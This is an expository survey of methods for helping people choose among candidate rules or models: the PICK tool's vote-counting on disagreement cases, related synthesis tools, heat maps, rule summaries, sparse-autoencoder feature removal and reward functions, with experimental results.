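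## Do people choose better from written rules or from cases on which the rules differ?

DivDis never shows people its candidates, because they are heads of a neural network, which people can't read. When the candidates are written expressions, a learner can show people either the list or cases on which the rules differ. Prasad and colleagues compared the two options, and people who judged cases did better on all seven problems, although on some the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

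Their tool is called PICK, for Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout. It is meant for people who ask a language model to write something they can't easily check, such as a *regular expression*, a compact pattern that describes a set of strings. In September 2025 the researchers had GPT-5 write a pattern for dates with the day first, as in 31-12-2025. It returned this:

`^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$`

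The reply included a warning that the pattern didn't check whether the day exists in the given month. A worse fault is that the pattern requires the month first, so it accepts 12-31-2025 and rejects 31-12-2025. This fault is much easier to see from the two dates than from the pattern itself.

### How PICK counts votes

PICK works as follows:

1. The user describes the rule in ordinary words, and a language model writes about four candidate expressions. The candidates can also come from several different models, or from deliberately introducing mistakes that people are known to make.
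2. PICK merges candidates that mean the same thing. For two remaining candidates A and B, it computes the cases that A covers and B doesn't, L(A) ∩ ¬L(B), and the cases that B covers and A doesn't, L(B) ∩ ¬L(A). Here L(A) is the set of all cases that A covers.
3. It draws two cases from these differences and shows them side by side. The user accepts or rejects each one, or answers "unsure", which has no effect on the votes.
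4. An accepted case is a vote for every candidate that covers it and a vote against every candidate that doesn't. A rejected case is a vote against every candidate that covers it, but the other candidates gain nothing. Otherwise a candidate could win just because the user had rejected cases that belonged to its rivals.
5. A candidate with two votes against it drops out. PICK stops when no candidates are left, or when one is left and has enough votes in its favour.

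Prasad and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a pattern that matches Unix file paths, the addresses of files on a computer. The model supplied four candidates, R1 to R4. Each cell below gives the votes for and against a candidate after the user's answer:

| String shown | Answer | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/a/a` | accept | 1 for, 0 against | 0 for, 1 against | 0 for, 1 against | 1 for, 0 against |
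| `../a/` | accept | 1 for, 1 against | 1 for, 1 against | out | 2 for, 0 against |
| `/a` | accept | 2 for, 1 against | out | out | 3 for, 0 against |
| `//` | reject | out | out | out | 3 for, 0 against |

Four answers were enough to choose R4, and the user didn't have to read any of the patterns. The last answer is debatable, since Unix systems generally accept `//` as a path. If the user had accepted it, R1 and R4 would each have had one vote against them, and PICK would have shown more cases. PICK selects the rule that fits the user's judgments, so it can't correct a user who is wrong about file paths.

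Requiring two votes to eliminate a candidate rule protects against slips. Any wrong answer, whether it accepts or rejects, counts as one vote against the correct rule, so a single mistake can't remove it. In early trials, one vote eliminated a candidate, and many participants ended up with none left. This happened much less often with a threshold of two.

The protection weakens as the number of questions grows. Suppose a person gets each case wrong with probability 0.1, independently, and never goes back to correct an answer. The chance that the correct rule has received two votes against it is about 19 per cent after 8 cases and about 49 per cent after 16. PICK displays all earlier answers so that users can change them, and a change can restore an eliminated candidate, but few participants in the experiments used this feature.

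Some pairs of rules also differ on too few cases to reach the two-vote threshold. For example, the patterns `a*` and `a+` both match any run of a's and differ only on the empty string. PICK then lowers the threshold to the number of cases available, in this example one. A single mistake can therefore decide the result when the candidates are nearly identical, which is also when people are most likely to be unsure.

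### Text patterns and access rules

The main experiment used regular expressions. Prasad and colleagues recruited people online who had programmed before and had at least seen regular expressions, and put 50 in each of three groups. One group read a list of four candidates and chose one, with the options "none is correct" and "unsure". The other two groups judged cases in PICK, one with the list of candidates in view and one with it hidden. These were the percentages who reached the right answer:

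| Problem | Read the list only | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Names of variables | 50% | 58% | 58% |

For the words and the dates, both groups that judged cases did significantly better than the group that read the list (p < 0.001 each time). For the times, only the group with the hidden list did so (p = 0.024). That is weaker evidence than the same p-value from a single test, because the researchers ran twelve comparisons on these four problems. If none of the differences were real, at least one p-value that low would turn up about a quarter of the time. The differences for variable names were not significant.

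The problem about words shows how readers make mistakes. The rule was that a word has at least two letters, all of them a or b, with a b in every even position. The correct pattern was `((a|b)b)+(a|b)?`, which means "any letter and then a b, repeated, with an optional extra letter at the end". Only 11 of the 50 readers chose it. Nineteen chose `((a|b)b)+`, which lacks the optional letter and so matches only words of even length. To see the mistake, a reader has to think of a word with an odd number of letters, whereas a person who is shown the word *aba* only has to check that its second letter is a b.

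Cases helped less with variable names, possibly because the decisive cases were strange. A name had to start with a letter or an underscore, and could continue with any letters, digits or underscores. The correct pattern and its closest rival differ only on names made entirely of underscores, such as `__`, which fits the description but doesn't look like a variable name. Participants were told to follow the description and not their intuition, but a person who relied on intuition would have voted against the correct pattern.

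Experience with regular expressions didn't prevent mistakes. Thirteen of the 50 readers used them regularly, and none of the 13 solved both the problem about words and the one about dates.

Hiding the list made no significant difference on any problem, but each group had only 50 people, and even the 18-point gap for times was not significant. In each of the two groups that judged cases, 44 of 50 participants said that seeing the list was useful or would have been. Among the most experienced participants, 6 of the 10 who saw the list said that on every problem they would have confidently chosen from it without cases, compared with 2 of the 14 who hadn't seen it. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to be careful about showing the list just because users ask for it.

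A second experiment used access-control policies, which state who may do what to which documents or machines. One policy covered a gradebook that faculty, teaching assistants and students could open, and the same person could be both an assistant and a student. Each case was a single request, such as an assistant asking to grade an assignment. Every list of candidate policies had one that was correct, one that allowed too much, one that allowed too little, and one that did both.

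| Problem | Read the list only | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Both groups that judged cases did significantly better on the accounting policy. Only the group that could see the list did significantly better on the gradebook (p = 0.043), and neither group did on the third problem. The pattern is still fairly consistent, with gains of 14 to 30 points on all three problems.

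It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the cases themselves. People who used PICK answered a series of questions about each problem, while people who read the list made one choice and could make it quickly. The researchers don't report times, because they couldn't tell whether participants were doing something else during the study. The regular-expression experiment also used an early, less efficient way of choosing cases, so its participants answered more questions than they would in the finished tool. A fairer comparison would make readers spend as long on the list as others spend on cases. But extra time might not help, since it made no significant difference in the capture-the-flag follow-up.

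### When every rule on the list is wrong

The list for calendar dates contained no correct pattern, and participants didn't know this. They could succeed only by choosing "none is correct" or, in PICK, by eliminating all four candidates.

Of the 50 people who read the list, 13 rightly said that none of the patterns was correct, 5 were unsure, and 32 chose a wrong pattern. The most popular choice, with 19 votes, swapped the long and short months, so it accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January. Six people chose a pattern that accepts only two-digit years, although the description asked for four digits. The people who chose a wrong pattern probably compared the candidates with one another and took the best, which is sensible if the right answer is on the list.

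PICK participants only had to reject an invalid date such as 04/31/2026 when it appeared, and their votes were used to eliminate candidate rules. They could do this without suspecting that anything was wrong with the list, and at least two thirds of the participants ended with no candidates left.

That figure may include people who eliminated every candidate by mistake, since on this problem they would score as correct. The other three problems limit how often this could have happened. With the list hidden, 28, 16 and 42 per cent of participants got those problems wrong, an average of 29 per cent. Even if all of them had eliminated every candidate, that would be less than half of the 66 per cent on the dates problem. An empty list was therefore evidence, though far from proof, that the right rule was missing.

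In the experiment on access control, people often rejected every policy even though a correct one was always available. Those who judged cases were two to four times as likely to do this as those who read the policies. Prasad and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test its significance. The likely reason is how PICK treats mistakes. Two mistakes remove the correct policy, and the user's correct answers remove the others, so none are left. A reader who makes a mistake usually chooses the wrong policy instead of rejecting them all.

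Ending up with no policy is a nuisance that the reader notices at once, whereas a reader who chooses a slightly wrong policy (a false acceptance) may not find out until someone opens a document they shouldn't have seen. In the access-control experiment, readers who chose wrongly seemed to prefer the policies that allowed a little too much or a little too little over the one that allowed too much in some cases and too little in others.

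When PICK runs out of candidates, the user can reword the request. PICK sends all the user's earlier judgments of cases to the language model with the new wording, then applies them again to the new candidates. A new candidate that repeats an old mistake therefore gets votes against it immediately.

How reliably PICK detects a missing rule depends on how many votes a winner needs. For example, the tidying robot might use PICK with the same four rules, but the owner means "red toys". The owner wants the red toy car on the table put away, and wants the red sock on the floor, the blue toy car on the table and the red mug left alone. "Red objects" and "objects on the floor" each have two votes against them and drop out, while "toys" and "toys on the floor" have one each. If the next case is another red toy on a table, which the owner also wants put away, "toys on the floor" drops out too. That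 leaves only "toys", with two votes in its favour.

The released version of PICK requires one vote by default, so it would stop here and choose the wrong rule. With the four votes required in the experiments, the robot would continue to show objects that "toys" covers and objects that it doesn't, and the first blue toy would eliminate that rule. The results for calendar dates therefore come from a stricter setting than the released version's default.

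### Novices and trained people on temporal logic

The third experiment used *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for rules about sequences of events. The sequences showed a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. One rule was that the red light is on at exactly one moment. A tempting but wrong way to write this rule is a formula that means "at some point red is on, and it stays off for ever after". If the red light flashes twice, the sequence breaks the rule but satisfies the formula, because red stays off after the second flash. Anyone who watches the sequence can see that the light came on twice.

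Prasad and colleagues took the problems from two earlier studies of people who had learned the language: *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) and a 2024 follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and others. The candidates were the formulas those people had written, both right and wrong. Fifty online participants, who didn't need to know any temporal logic, then judged sequences of lights without seeing the formulas, and this time no group read a list of candidates.

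Over the three problems, the PICK participants found the right formula in 84 of 150 attempts (56.0 per cent). The trained participants had found it 43.3 per cent of the time in the 2023 study and 44.0 per cent in the follow-up.

The novices' better performance is less impressive than it seems, because the two groups did different tasks. The trained people had to write a formula from an English description, which Greenman and colleagues found was the most common source of errors in their study. The PICK participants only had to narrow down a list that always included the correct formula. The comparison doesn't show whether trained people would have done worse if they had chosen from the same list.

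The lead also comes mainly from one problem. Prasad and colleagues give the odds of success for PICK participants as a multiple of the odds for trained participants:

| Problem | Number of candidates | Compared with the 2023 study | Compared with the 2024 follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red is on at exactly one moment | 9 | 6.27 | 6.38 |
| Red is on for a while, then off for good | 7 | 1.64 | 1.18 |
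| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | 3 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

Only the first row shows significant differences. On the third problem, the novices did nominally worse than the trained people, although they had only three candidates to choose from. The researchers also tested whether novices were at most 10 percentage points worse than trained people. The results supported this for the first problem when compared with both studies, for the second when compared with one, and for the third with neither.

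The experiment does show that people can often select a formula in a language they may never have learned. The median participant who found the right formula judged 14 sequences when there were nine candidates, 16 when there were seven, and 8 when there were three. The number of questions doesn't grow in proportion to the number of candidates, because each answer counts for or against every candidate.

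### Why show two cases at once?

PICK shows cases in pairs because of research on *contrasting cases*, which are alike except in some feature that a person might otherwise overlook. James and Eleanor Gibson argued in 1955 that people learn to tell similar things apart by comparing them side by side. At a wine tasting, for example, a person may notice little about a single glass but can describe how it differs from the one next to it.

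For the robot, a good contrasting pair would be a red toy car on a table and the same car on the floor. Only the place differs, so the owner will almost certainly consider whether place matters. But asking about this pair is inefficient, because all four rules give the same answer for the car on the floor and only the label for the car on the table can eliminate any of them. Labels for the red toy car on the table and the red sock on the floor would identify the rule, but these cases differ in both kind and place, so the owner may not notice which difference matters.

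PICK chooses pairs of cases for what they reveal about the candidate rules, so the two cases may differ in more than one feature. Prasad and colleagues recognise that the most informative cases aren't always the clearest. The date 10-10-2012 might separate two patterns very well, but it doesn't show the user which number is the day. 22-04-2012 separates fewer patterns but makes the order obvious. PICK therefore also uses cases suggested by the language model, which may mean more to a person than the ones PICK computes. The experiments didn't compare pairs with single cases, so the argument for pairs rests on the psychological research.

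REGAE, an earlier tool for regular expressions by Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues (2020), follows the theory more closely. It shows each string that a pattern rejects next to a similar string that the pattern accepts, and highlights the character that caused the rejection. Their paper, *Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples*, cites experiments in which people who saw one example at a time attended to superficial details, while people who compared several noticed deeper structure.

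### Other tools that ask about disagreements

REGAE starts with strings that the user supplies and labels, and looks for patterns that fit them. When the user selects two patterns and requests corner cases, it converts each pattern to a finite automaton, then builds two more automata for the strings that only the first or only the second pattern accepts. It then finds strings that together use every transition in these two automata, so that each part of the difference appears in at least one example. For a phone number that may start with a plus sign, two of the patterns look almost the same, but one allows a single plus sign and the other any number of them. A string with two plus signs distinguishes them because only the second pattern accepts it.

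Twelve computer science students each did one task with REGAE and another with a simpler version, in which they had to think of their own counterexamples and could mark parts of a pattern as wanted or unwanted. All 12 succeeded with REGAE, taking 7.3 minutes on average. Only 4 succeeded with the simpler version, and the average was 12.5 minutes even though the researchers stopped everyone at 15. Seven of the 12 had trouble judging rules even a piece at a time. They said they found it hard to decide which parts of a pattern to mark because they didn't know what the finished pattern should look like.

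This result can't be attributed to the cases alone, because REGAE also let students mark parts of their own examples. They could specify, for instance, that a plus sign must appear exactly as written but the digits after it could be any digits. All 12 students used this feature, and the experiment didn't separate its effect from that of the generated strings. But seven students adopted generated strings as counterexamples, so for them the tool had done the searching that people find hard.

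The best evidence in favour of showing rules comes from FlashProg, a tool that extracts data from documents after the user highlights a few examples. Up to 10³⁰ programs may fit those examples, too many to list. In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (2015), Mayer, Soares and colleagues gave users two ways to choose among them. In one, users read the most likely program in English and could replace any part of it with an alternative. In the other, the tool ran the programs on the user's document, found places where their results differed, and asked which result was right.

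Both methods significantly reduced errors, and neither changed how long people took. Users slightly preferred the questions, which surprised the researchers because earlier users had asked to see the programs. The researchers suggest that the questions show people where the ambiguity is, whereas someone reading a program has to notice a mistake before correcting it.

FlashProg's rules may have been easier to judge than those in PICK's list because they were in English and users could deal with one part at a time instead of comparing four whole expressions. The English alone probably doesn't explain the benefit, since writing specifications in English didn't make them easier to check in the capture-the-flag experiment. Neither PICK nor FlashProg directly tests how well people choose between rules as short as "put away toys" and "put away red objects". An owner might well choose correctly from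 a list of such short rules.

TiCoder applies the same idea to ordinary programming. It uses a language model to generate tests and several versions of a program, runs the tests on all the versions, and shows the user tests on which the versions disagree. For example, if the user wants the elements that two lists share, some versions will keep duplicates and others won't, so a useful test has a repeated element. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined", and in one mode described in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), can also supply the correct output. TiCoder then removes every version that contradicts an answer. It has no second vote, so one wrong answer can remove the right program.

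*Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that 15 professional developers judged generated code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and found the work less demanding. This agrees with PICK's results, but the study compared tests with no help, so it gives little evidence about whether a list of described alternatives would have worked as well.

In all of these experiments, participants worked from a description that somebody else had written, which complicates the results. *Multi-modal Synthesis of Regular Expressions* (2019) examined why some of the 20 people in its study had chosen wrong patterns. Some had understood the task differently from the researchers, so they may have found exactly the rule they had in mind and still been marked wrong. An owner thinking of their own toys can't misread the task in this way, though they may not yet have decided what to do about model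 ships.

### What the cases have to be like

PICK works only with rules for which a program can compute what one rule covers and another doesn't, produce examples from that difference, and tell whether two rules are equivalent. Regular expressions and linear temporal logic allow this. Access-control policies do too, once the program limits the number of people and documents it considers.

A person must also be able to judge each case easily. Access control requests stay easy to judge however long the policy gets, because each still names one person, one action and one resource. Sequences of two or three moments were enough to separate even the longer temporal formulas. The advantage of cases should therefore grow as the rules get longer, but Prasad and colleagues didn't test this, since they kept their policies short so that people could read them.

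Database queries are a harder case. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) describes APEL, which turns a question in English into several candidate queries, runs them on a small database, and asks a person which result is right. University students who used it selected correct queries more often than the program that proposed them. But no general method can decide whether one query covers everything that another does, so APEL can only look for differences on particular data. The results can also be hard to check. If one query returns an average of 41.2 and another returns 43.7, a person has to calculate the average to know which is right. APEL's participants struggled with such questions even with small databases.

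The robot's neural heads fail PICK's requirements in a different way, because a program can't list every possible input on which two heads would disagree. It can only find photographs on which they disagree, as DivDis does. If the heads agree on every available photograph, PICK's method leaves no more questions to put to the person, although the heads may still classify next month's toys differently.

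## Can a person choose a hypothesis from an explanation of it?

When two neural heads give the same answer on every photograph the robot has, labelling those photographs can't tell them apart, but the heads may reach their answers in different ways. The owner can't read a head directly, so the robot has to show a substitute, which could be a picture of the image regions that influenced an answer, a short list of rules that imitates the head, a description of the features inside it, or a sentence from a language model. The owner judges the substitute, and the robot then keeps, changes or drops the head. This choice is sound only if the substitute matches what the head does in the cases that matter to the owner.

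### Choosing a head from a heat map

Lee and colleagues suggest heat maps as another way to pick a head in DivDis. They use Grad-CAM, which weights each of the network's internal feature maps by how strongly a head's score depends on it, adds the weighted maps together, and lays the result over the image. The bright areas are the ones that raised the score.

The researchers tried this on one training image from the task that joins handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks. Both heads predicted the correct label, so the label could not distinguish them, but one head's map was bright over the digit and the other's over the vehicle. The researchers knew that the vehicle was the intended feature, so they could pick the second head from that image alone.

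The researchers demonstrated this themselves and did not test it with other people. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a suitable test, in which people choose between two models with similar validation scores, only one of which has a bug, after seeing explanations of both. The maps are also easy to read because the digit and the vehicle sit in separate parts of the picture, whereas a toy and its redness occupy the same pixels.

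People can learn something from highlighted regions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed people ten of its predictions, including one mistake on a wolf without snow and one on a husky with snow. At first, more than a third trusted the classifier, and a little under half mentioned snow as a possible clue. Trust dropped substantially once people saw which regions had influenced the predictions. The sample was small, and the ten predictions already included both kinds of mistake, so the explanations helped people understand errors they could already see.

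*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later husky-and-wolf experiment in which every real explanation method helped people predict the classifier's answers better than a control did. Participants in the control group saw a map that had nothing to do with the classifier, in case people try harder when they have a picture to study.

A shortcut such as snow is easy to recognise once somebody points it out. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in training images and assessed three kinds of explanation: heat maps, concepts that the network responds to, and rankings of influential training images. These were ineffective when the user didn't know which shortcut to look for, especially one like a blurred background. Heat maps also wrongly indicated the shortcut in networks that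 didn't use it, which could lead an owner to reject the right head. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts.

A map can also be perfectly accurate and still fail to separate two heads. Suppose the shared network measures t, which is 1 for a toy and 0 for anything else, and h, the object's height above the floor in metres. Each head puts an object away if its score is above zero:

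- Head A: 2t − 1
- Head B: 2t − 1 − 2 max(0, h − 1)

| Photograph | Head A | Head B | Heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car on the floor (h = 0) | 1, put away | 1, put away | identical |
| Toy car on a table (h = 0.7) | 1, put away | 1, put away | identical |
| White mug on a table (h = 0.7) | −1, leave | −1, leave | identical |
| Model ship on a shelf (h = 1.8) | 1, put away | −0.6, leave | different |

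Below one metre the extra term in head B is zero, and small changes in height leave it at zero. The two heads therefore have the same scores and the same sensitivity to every internal feature, and Grad-CAM computes its maps only from these. An owner who wants the ship left on its shelf needs head B, but cannot learn this from the map of any toy on the floor or a table. The maps differ for the ship, but the heads' answers differ there too, so the robot could just ask the owner for a label.

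### Finding mistakes in a simplified rule list

A heat map explains one answer at a time. If the learner also chooses which cases to explain, it may never show the ones it gets confidently wrong. A person who sees sensible explanations for the chosen cases may then conclude that the classifier is better than it is. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) call this overestimate *narrative bias* in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*.

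Their alternative, *explanatory guided learning*, is close to an equivalence query, with a summary in place of the hypothesis:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples collected so far.
2. Find a readable model g, such as a short decision tree, that minimises M(h, g) + λΩ(g). M measures how much g disagrees with h, Ω measures how complicated g is, and λ sets the balance between them.
3. Show the person each rule in g together with the cases it covers.
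4. Ask for one or more cases that the rules get wrong, add them with their correct labels to the training data, and return to step 1.

The summaries in Popordanoska and colleagues' experiments usually had between 5 and 30 rules. One rule, from data on hepatitis patients, predicted death for anyone aged between 38.5 and 48.5 with an alkaline phosphate reading above 73. The researchers expect a doctor to be able to judge such a rule with little effort.

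The researchers tested the method on an artificial problem with 100 red points in 25 tight clusters and 941 blue points everywhere else. Each learner started with five labelled points and acquired 100 more. The measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Averaged over all the rounds, guided learning scored 0.70, compared with 0.55 and 0.52 for two learners that chose their own cases. Those learners repeatedly requested labels at the edges of clusters they had already found. The advantage was much less clear on 15 real datasets, where guided learning was best or tied for best on eight. The researchers then planted clusters of costly mistakes in the same data, which should have favoured guided learning, but it was best or tied for best on only seven.

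In the simulations, a program that knew the correct labels acted as the supervisor instead of a person. It usually picked the rule with the worst score and returned one of its mistakes. A less attentive version chose rules more randomly, and performance hardly dropped. But even that version returned a real mistake whenever the summary contained one. People in the capture-the-flag experiments often failed to do this, so the simulations leave out the most important error, which is accepting a wrong rule.

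Even a perfect supervisor can correct only what the summary shows. Write L(a, b) for the share of cases on which a and b disagree, h* for the target and g* for its summary. Then

L(h, h*) ≤ L(h, g) + L(g, g*) + L(g*, h*) ≤ L(g, g*) + 2ρ,

where ρ is the largest disagreement between any classifier the learner can use and its summary. Once the person has corrected every visible mistake, L(g, g*) is zero, but the classifier may still be wrong on a share 2ρ of cases. If ρ is 5 per cent, that is one case in ten. The model ship needs far less room than that. If it is one object in 500 and the only thing above a metre, "put away toys" describes head A exactly and agrees with head B on 99.8 per cent of objects. The owner may well see the same sentence for both.

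Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that even a summary that reproduces every answer of a classifier can mislead people about whether to trust it, because different features can carry the same information. If all the toys in a house are red and nothing else is, the sentence "put away toys" reproduces every answer of a head that responds only to redness. An owner who reads that sentence approves it, but the head fails on the first blue toy.

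They then built such a summary on purpose. Their classifier for bail decisions used race and gender. The misleading rule list left both out and used features experts would expect, such as prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this list than when they saw the real rules. Ordinary summaries aren't designed to deceive, so this figure doesn't measure how often they mislead people. It does show that these experts judged the classifier by the features the list mentioned, and nothing in the list could have alerted them to the omission.

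### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Another approach is to look inside the network. Marks, Rager and colleagues did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) for a classifier that identifies a person's profession from a short biography. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so profession and gender fitted the labels equally well. They held out a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses for testing.

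They first trained *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks that rewrite the activity inside a language model as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Here x is the activity at one point in the model, vᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part of x that the features don't capture. The researchers estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's performance, and kept the 67 features that mattered.

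The researchers interpreted each of 67 features in a profession classifier by looking at the passages that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when it was removed. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, such as one that promotes female-associated language in women's biographies, and set them to zero. Choosing whether to keep or remove each feature selects one of 2⁶⁷ possible edited classifiers, so the person effectively chooses among about 10²⁰ hypotheses without reading any of them whole.

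| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An accuracy of 50 per cent on gender means that the answers carry no information about it. The edited and retrained classifier came close to one trained on data that separated the two hypotheses, although the researchers had used no labels from such data. Their choice of features also compared well with an automatic one. Removing the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data gave the same accuracy on profession but only 62.9 per cent on the worst group.

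This is the best evidence that judging an explanation can replace distinguishing labels, because the researchers then measured the edited classifier's behaviour on the cases where the hypotheses differ. But they had set up the problem themselves, so they knew that gender was the shortcut when they judged the features. Somebody without that knowledge might have kept more of the wrong features. The leftover term ε(x) accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activity, and the researchers would have missed a shortcut hidden there. The method also requires parts that people can interpret. When Marks and colleagues tried single neurons instead, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

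The result is now historical, since the language model, Pythia-70M, was tiny. The successors from 2025 and 2026 use larger models but mostly leave the person out. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, selects features with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect the shortcut. Its developers used both human evaluation and a language model to confirm that the selected features match the concepts they are supposed to represent. The score is the share of the possible improvement that removal achieves:

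S = (A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before).

For the profession accuracies that Marks and colleagues obtained without retraining, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Aligned Training* (2026) use versions of this test to compare ways of training autoencoders. The models in *Aligned Training* include Gemma 2 2B, which is roughly 30 times the size of Pythia-70M. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies a similar idea to images and removes any feature whose activity is higher by some threshold when the shortcut is present.

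All these automatic versions need somebody to name the shortcut and mark the examples that contain it, which the person's judgment was supposed to make unnecessary. The newer work therefore shows how cleanly a program can remove a known shortcut. Whether people can recognise an unknown one in a larger model remains largely untested.

### Choosing a sentence from a language model

Sentences are the easiest explanations to read. In *Hypothesis Search* (2023), Wang, Zelikman and colleagues used them for puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the result on a new grid. GPT-4 wrote 64 possible rules in English for each puzzle, and a person picked a correct one if there was one. GPT-4 then turned the chosen rule into eight programs, ran them on the example grids, and had up to three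 rounds to repair them.

| Method | Puzzles solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly | 17 |
| GPT-4 writes programs without an English rule | 23 |
| GPT-4 condenses its 64 rules to 8 | 30 |
| A person selects one of the 64 rules | 33 |
| People write the rule themselves | 45 |

The person found a correct sentence for 49 puzzles, and 33 of those sentences led to a correct program. For the other 51 puzzles, there was no correct sentence to choose. Selection by a person solved only three more puzzles than automatic condensing.

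Wang and colleagues brought in a person mainly to save money. Testing one candidate sentence could cost $1.50, so testing all 64 could cost $96 per puzzle. With one exception, every program that reproduced all the examples also solved the new grid, so with a larger budget they could have tested every candidate and done without the person. The scores are out of date, since later models do far better on puzzles of this kind.

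The examples in an ARC puzzle nearly always leave only one possible rule, whereas programs for all four of the robot's rules would pass every test on the owner's examples. A person's choice is useful when the examples leave several rules possible, as they do for the robot, but ARC provides little evidence of how good that choice would be.

The 16 failures show why approving a sentence isn't the same as approving a program. For one puzzle, a person had written a rule that mentioned a "color pattern on the left side" of the grid. GPT-4 took the first three columns to be the pattern and wrote the wrong program. It wrote the right program from its own sentence, which described a 3×3 coloured square. A human reader could reasonably accept either sentence. Similarly, an owner who approves "put away toys" hasn't decided whether the dog's rubber bone counts as a toy, but the robot's program will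 either treat it as one or not.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

All of these methods depend on a person becoming suspicious of a wrong hypothesis. Experiments on AI advice measure a related ability, although their participants judge single answers rather than whole hypotheses.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies. In one, on a task called RAVEN, seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, and adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. When separate groups saw different kinds of support on that task, the group given a language model's explanations recovered from the AI's mistakes least often and the group shown predicted probabilities recovered most often, but the differences weren't significant. On another task, explanations led to the most agreement with the AI's right answers and the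 best recovery from its wrong ones. The effect of explanations therefore depends on the task, and these results can't be assumed to hold for robots and toys.

People's own reports are mildly encouraging. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants assessed claims with an AI system's help and rated having explanations as more helpful than having none. They said they used the explanations 55.5 per cent of the time when the system was right and 48.1 per cent when it was wrong. Some found errors in the reasoning by comparing the explanation with the evidence. The seven-point gap is small, and it measures how often people said they used the explanations rather than how often they detected mistakes.

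*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It cites an experiment in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence rather than assessing its content. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the kinds of explanation they liked and trusted least. Asking owners which explanation they prefer would therefore be a poor way to choose one.

An explanation's value for head selection depends on how it changes the owner's acceptance rates for correct and wrong rules. In the earlier calculation, the owner accepted 65 per cent of correct rules and 35 per cent of wrong ones, so a yes raised the probability that a rule was correct from 50 to 65 per cent. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by 15 percentage points, the probability after a yes falls to about 62 per cent, though the owner will probably feel surer. If it only lowers acceptance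 of wrong rules, to 20 per cent, the probability after a yes rises to 76 per cent.

Two explanations may sometimes work better than one. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), reviewing earlier experiments, notes that people are more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflict. If a robot highlighted only the red paint on a car but reported "because it is a toy", its owner would have a reason to ask more questions. The review also warns that when both explanations are wrong, they can doubly mislead people.

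### Testing an explanation against behaviour

One defence of explanations is that a program can check them, so nobody has to take them on trust. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system that does this for text classifiers. A language model examines training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but shouldn't matter for the task. For each pattern, it writes a description in ordinary language, a short justification and an executable true-or-false test for whether a text contains the pattern. Another language model then edits texts to produce counterfactual versions, which show whether the classifier depends on the pattern.

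The robot could treat a heat map the same way. If the bright area covers the whole of a red toy car, the robot can generate a picture of the car in blue and run the head on both. If the answer changes, the head uses colour. The owner then only has to decide whether colour should matter, which is much easier than working out from a highlight whether it does. The answer also no longer depends on the map being faithful.

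This kind of check covers only the changes that a person or program tries. Repainting the car or moving it from the floor to a table changes the output of neither head A nor head B. The two heads differ only on pictures of a toy more than a metre up, and if the training photographs show nothing that high, a search for patterns in those photographs is unlikely to suggest changing the height.

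## Can a designer choose between reward functions?

Like the two heads, two reward functions can produce identical behaviour in every situation that the designer has tried and still differ elsewhere. As a hypothesis about what an agent should pursue, a reward function scores each *trajectory*, the sequence of situations the agent passes through, and the agent looks for the trajectory with the highest score. The score is often a weighted sum of features:

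r(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is the trajectory, each φ measures a feature of it, such as how many toys end up in the box, and each weight w sets how much that feature counts for or against the trajectory.

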